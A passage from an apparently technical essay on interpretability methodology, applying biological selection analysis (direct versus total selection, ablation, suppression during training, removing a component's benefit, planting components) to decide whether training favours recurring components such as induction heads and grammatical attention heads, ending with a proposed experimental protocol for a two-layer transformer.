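The runs agreed partly because they all started from the same model, which already contained the links between the features and correct answers. Some of these links might differ among models pretrained with different seeds, and checking which features recur across those models would then help to expose them. Links that come from the problems or the grading program would remain.

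### Direct and total selection

Biologists have a standard way to separate drivers from passengers when they have measured both. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed it in 1983. Suppose the fitness w of an individual, or here of an output, depends on two traits:

w = 1 + β₁(s₁ − s̄₁) + β₂(s₂ − s̄₂) + noise

where s̄₁ and s̄₂ are the averages, and the noise is unrelated to either trait. The coefficient β₁ is the direct selection on the first trait, meaning its effect when the second stays the same. The covariance of each trait with w, which is the selection term of the Price equation, is then

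Cov(w, s₁) = β₁ Var(s₁) + β₂ Cov(s₁, s₂)

Cov(w, s₂) = β₁ Cov(s₁, s₂) + β₂ Var(s₂)

Each trait's total change therefore includes a part that it gets from the other. For any number of traits, we can write the total changes as a list S, the direct effects as a list β, and the variances and covariances of the traits as a matrix P. Then S = Pβ, and

β = P⁻¹S

This is ordinary multiple regression applied to fitness. As an example, take two traits with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Selection raises the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.4. The direct effects are

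β₁ = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.5

β₂ = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

The second trait is a pure passenger. It rises by 0.4 only because it shares 80 percent of the first trait's rise.

Soubki and colleagues calculated w and all 15 scores for the same answers, so they already have most of what this calculation needs. They could add answer length as a sixteenth trait and see which features still have a direct effect, without any new training. Extending the analysis to all 32,768 latents would be much harder, because with only 512 answers, many different sets of direct effects would fit the data equally well.

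The method can also go wrong if the analysis leaves out the feature that training actually favours. Suppose training favours only short answers, with a direct effect of 0.5. Two other features have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with shortness, and 0.72 with each other, so they rise by 0.45 and 0.40. If we include shortness, both features have a direct effect of zero. If we leave it out, they appear to have direct effects of 0.34 and 0.16, and we would wrongly conclude that training favoured both.

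Very high correlations also let tiny errors reverse the answer. With a correlation of 0.99, total changes of 0.500 and 0.495 give direct effects of 0.5 and 0. If a small error raises the second change to 0.505, the direct effects become roughly 0 and 0.5, so the wrong trait appears to be favoured. With a correlation of exactly 1, the matrix P has no inverse, and only an experiment can separate the effects of the two traits.

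## Which experiments show that a recurring component is favoured?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change training, either by blocking a component to see whether the loss rises or by removing its benefit to see whether it still forms. Easier tests leave other explanations open, and different tests can give conflicting results. Chen and colleagues applied several tests to the attention heads that link grammatically related words. Comparing 25 models suggested that the heads made no difference, but suppressing them during training made the models worse at grammar.

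### Removing the component from the finished network

Ablation, or removing a component, shows whether a network currently uses it. Removing almost any component does some harm, so the damage has to be compared with that from removing others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model repeat a sequence it has already seen. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm.

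*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the damage from removing the strongest induction head with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. Using only 24 limits how strong the evidence can be, because the P-value can't fall below 1/25, or 0.04, even if removing the induction head does the most damage. Three models had that P-value. Removing the block of neurons in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the induction head, or more.

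Removing a useful component can have little effect if other components take over its work. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer to match images and copy their labels. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers can remove 70 to 90 percent of a model's heads without catastrophic failure. Many of those heads may still do useful work that the remaining heads can take over.

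Ablating the finished network also does not reveal components that mattered only earlier in training. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct link between the first-layer heads and the output in the finished network, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that these heads had once helped lower the loss. The image classifiers' class-selective neurons may be similar. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up study that found networks need such neurons only briefly, early in training.

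### Correlating strength with performance

Chen and colleagues measured the grammatical heads by checking how often attention in the best head for each kind of grammatical relation correctly linked a word to the word it depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability.

Neither the loss nor the BLiMP score correlated significantly with the heads' strength across the 25 MultiBERTs, perhaps because, as *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests, the heads varied too little. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the loss in each run is

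L = a − bs + e

where s is the strength of the component, b is how much it lowers the loss, a is a constant and e covers everything else that varies. The size of the correlation between s and L is then

ρ = bσ_s / √(b²σ_s² + σ_e²)

where σ_s and σ_e are the standard deviations of s and e. If σ_s is close to zero, so is the correlation, however useful the component is.

If differences in the component shift the loss a fifth as much as everything else does, the correlation between the component and the loss is about 0.2. With 25 runs, only a correlation above about 0.4 is significant, so researchers would detect this one about 15 percent of the time. They would need about 200 runs to detect it 80 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −2,821 and −317, but an ordinary squared correlation can't be negative, so these figures don't show how strong a relationship could have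 gone undetected in their data.

A significant correlation wouldn't prove selection either, because a passenger that varies along with a favoured component has the same correlation with the loss. In *Reading Without a Reader*, models with stronger induction heads tended to benefit more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not significant (P = 0.14). The eight models also came from several families, so even a significant correlation could have reflected other differences between them.

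### Tracking when the component forms

A component can't have caused an improvement that came before it. To find the moment when a measure f starts to rise sharply, Chen and colleagues look for the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps. In three new runs of BERT, the grammatical heads emerged abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss began to fall steeply. The BLiMP score started its own sharp rise soon afterwards. This order counts against the idea that the heads were a late by-product of grammatical ability. Something else that formed at the same time as the heads could still have caused the improvement.

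That possibility is serious because many features form at about the same time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on several checkpoints together so that each latent can be tracked across them. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000, which is also when Trott's previous-token heads emerged. An ability that appears at that point will coincide with thousands of features, so the timing is only weak evidence linking it to any one of them.

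Timing is more informative when it varies between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability to do a task appeared at different times in different runs, and never appeared in some small models. In the runs they examined closely, it appeared at the same time as attention patterns suited to the task.

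The researchers then took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the ability. This shows that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns, which the timing alone could not show. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on the test example, so training may still have built these patterns because they helped with other text.

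### Suppressing or promoting it during training

Chen and colleagues next changed the training of BERT by adding a term to the loss:

L + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j), summed over grammatically related words

where γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, counted in both directions. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. They used three seeds per condition and compared the models after 100,000 steps, measuring the loss without the added term:

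| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression prevented both the abrupt rise in grammatical attention and the gain in grammar that normally follows. It raised the loss by 0.25, while the standard deviation between ordinary runs was about 0.02. Because the intervention changed the models far more than the seed did, it could reveal an effect that was not visible in the correlation. Promotion made the heads and the grammar gain appear earlier but eventually made the loss worse.

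The penalty may also have raised the loss by reducing attention to nearby words in general. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models no longer concentrated their attention on the nearest words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be a structure closely associated with the one they measured. Applying the same penalty to unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate the two explanations.

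The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with selection, because briefly suppressing the heads made the model slightly better. The evidence for this improvement is weak. The difference is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01 on each figure, which gives a one-sided P-value of about 0.11, although it was significant in the researchers' test on the unrounded figures. They also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

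Even if the improvement is real, training may still have favoured the heads. Without grammatical attention, the models adopted an alternative strategy after about 6,000 steps that seems to rely on more distant words, and Chen and colleagues think the two strategies compete. Gradient descent follows the current slope of the loss, so it could strengthen the heads because they lower the loss quickly, even if they delay something better. Similarly, yeast that had disabled an earlier gene could no longer benefit from repairing *ADE2*. Calling a component "favoured" describes why it grew and doesn't imply that the finished network is better for it. Experimenters should therefore measure the loss around the time the component normally forms as well as at the end.

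The heads formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training when the researchers lifted the suppression early, but the abrupt rise never came when they lifted it much later. A component's quick return is evidence that training favours it, but its failure to return may only mean that the network has learned another solution.

Suppressing a single head may fail because another can take its place. When Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, though more slowly. The penalty in the BERT experiment avoids this problem because it applies to whichever head attends most strongly.

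Researchers can also block chosen directions in the space of weights, as *Mode Dynamics* (2026) does in a transformer with 13,472 weights. At every step, the method replaces the gradient ∇ with

∇ − UUᵀ∇

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. This removes the part of the gradient that would move the weights along them. Each suppressed run starts from the same initial weights as an ordinary run. Repeating the ordinary run without suppression reproduced it exactly, so any difference must come from the suppression.

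### Taking away the benefit

Researchers can make a component useless instead of blocking it, so that it can still form. If training favoured the component because it was useful, it should then become weaker or rarer.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, reduced the incentive to form induction heads in models of one billion weights. Whenever two neighbouring tokens had occurred together earlier in the passage, they left the second one out of the loss, because an induction head could have predicted it by copying. This excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens, and the models developed fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, the models continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. Excluding equally many tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5 percent, so training on fewer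 tokens did not cause the drop.

The experiment also separated induction heads from in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. Models trained without the reward for copying still learned tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Over 34 such tasks, when none of the examples shared the test question's answer, these models averaged 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the ordinary model. The experiment therefore did not confirm that induction heads make in-context learning possible, which some researchers had inferred because the heads usually emerge just as models improve at it.

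Most of these results come from one seed per condition, with two supplementary runs. The changed loss also penalises copying rather than just making it useless. Suppose "green" follows "the" early in a passage, and "the" then occurs again. The next token counts towards the loss only if it hasn't already followed "the" in the passage, so "green" doesn't count. Copying is therefore wrong at every counted position where there is something to copy. The experiment shows that the number of induction heads depends on how they affect the loss, but not how many would form if they had no effect on it. To find out, researchers would have to exclude from the loss every position where copying makes a prediction, whether right or wrong.

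Another approach is to provide a component's benefit by other means. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a mechanism at the output that can copy tokens from the context. The rest of the network then relied on fewer induction heads, as we would expect if these heads normally grow because copying is useful. However, the mechanism also gives gradients a new route into the network, which may have changed how easily the heads form.

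For features tied together by the data, the corresponding test is to retrain with the tie broken. In the example of angry reviews, researchers could redistribute the exclamation marks so that angry reviews contain no more of them than others do. Both properties would remain as common as before. In the two-input model used earlier, this sets the correlation r to 0. The weight on exclamation marks then stays at zero throughout training, while the weight on anger still grows as

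w₁ = 1 − e^(−t)

If a feature disappears when it is separated from its usual companion, it was probably favoured only because of that companion. If it remains, it may have a benefit of its own, or it may simply form easily. Soubki and colleagues varied this kind of link by changing how often the hints were right.

### Putting it into the ancestor

Biologists can insert a single mutation into the ancestor and grow the mutant together with the original strain. The two differ only in that mutation, so there are no passengers, and it doesn't matter how easily the mutation would have arisen. Cooper defines the mutant's advantage as

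s = ln(M₁/M₀) − ln(W₁/W₀)

where M and W are the numbers of mutant and original cells, at the start (0) and after one unit of time (1). If both strains start with a million cells and a day later there are 60 million mutants and 40 million original cells, s is ln 60 − ln 40, or about 0.41 per day. For the parallel mutations in WspE, s was about 1.

The counterpart for networks is to plant a component at an early checkpoint, continue training without further help, and see whether the component stays. Persistence alone proves little, because training may simply leave a useless component where it is. Weight decay provides a null expectation. If a weight has no effect on the loss, then after t steps it will have shrunk to

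w_t = w₀(1 − ηλ)^t

where η is the learning rate and λ now stands for the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Attention scores depend on the product of two sets of weights, so a useless attention pattern should fade about twice as fast. If a planted pattern lasts much longer or grows, the loss is probably maintaining it.

Some experiments come close to showing that training favours a recurring component. Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the induction circuit in their working state from the start of training. Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the correct pattern in one of their experiments on artificial tasks, and the network learned the task almost at once. But both interventions stayed in place, so the experiments show that the component speeds up learning, not that training would keep it without the intervention.

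Copying the component's weights from a later checkpoint may not work. Ge and colleagues found that most features change direction drastically around step 1,000, so a transplanted head might read from the wrong directions. A component may also depend on another component. Induction heads, for example, rely on heads in an earlier layer that attend to the preceding token. When Singh and colleagues supplied only that attention pattern, the loss curve barely changed shape, but when they supplied the first layer's full contribution to the circuit, the sharp drop in the loss took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. A planted component could therefore fade because the component it depends on was missing, even though training would favour the two together.

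### A protocol for a small model

Induction heads are a good first case because it is easy to control how much they help. The experiment below uses a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, trained with weight decay on 64-token passages. The whole setup, including the matching rule, should be fixed before the main runs.

1. Train 25 networks with different initial weights and data orders. Show each one a list of n random tokens twice in a row, and score every head by

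   Σ A(n + i, i + 1) / (n − 1), summed over i = 1 to n − 1

   where A(j, k) is the attention from token j to token k. This is the average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy. With 50 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01. Count a run as having an induction head if any head scores above 0.5, whatever its position. Apply the same rule to the 25 networks before training.

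2. Train 25 more networks, leaving out of the loss every prediction made from a token that has already occurred in the passage. Copying then brings neither reward nor punishment. In another 25, leave out equally many predictions at random.

3. Restart ten of the original runs from the same initial weights and data order, with a penalty on attention to the token after the earlier copy. Apply the penalty to all heads. Repeat with a penalty on attention to the earlier copy itself, a possible passenger, and then with one on attention to a random earlier token. Measure the ordinary loss when induction heads normally form and again at the end.

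4. Return to checkpoints from before the heads form, in ten of the original runs. Reward induction attention until a head scores above 0.5, then remove the reward and continue training. Do the same with a pattern that should be of little use, such as attention to the token seven places back, and compare how quickly the two fade.

The second step is the most direct test. If induction heads form in all 25 networks with random omissions but in at most 19 of those where copying has no benefit, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.02). A drop to 19 would still mean that most of the recurrence had a cause other than the benefit of copying, such as how easily the heads form. A drop to two or three would be strong evidence that training favours the heads because they copy.

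In the third step, the two-sided P-value is 0.002 if the penalty on induction attention gives a higher loss than the random penalty in all ten pairs of runs. If only the penalty on the earlier copy raises the loss above that of the random penalty, the induction heads are more likely to be the passengers.

The evidence against selection would be clearest if induction heads formed just as often when copying had no benefit, suppressing them raised the loss no more than the random penalty did, and planted heads faded as fast as the useless pattern. The recurrence of induction heads in all 25 ordinary runs would then be no evidence that training favoured them.
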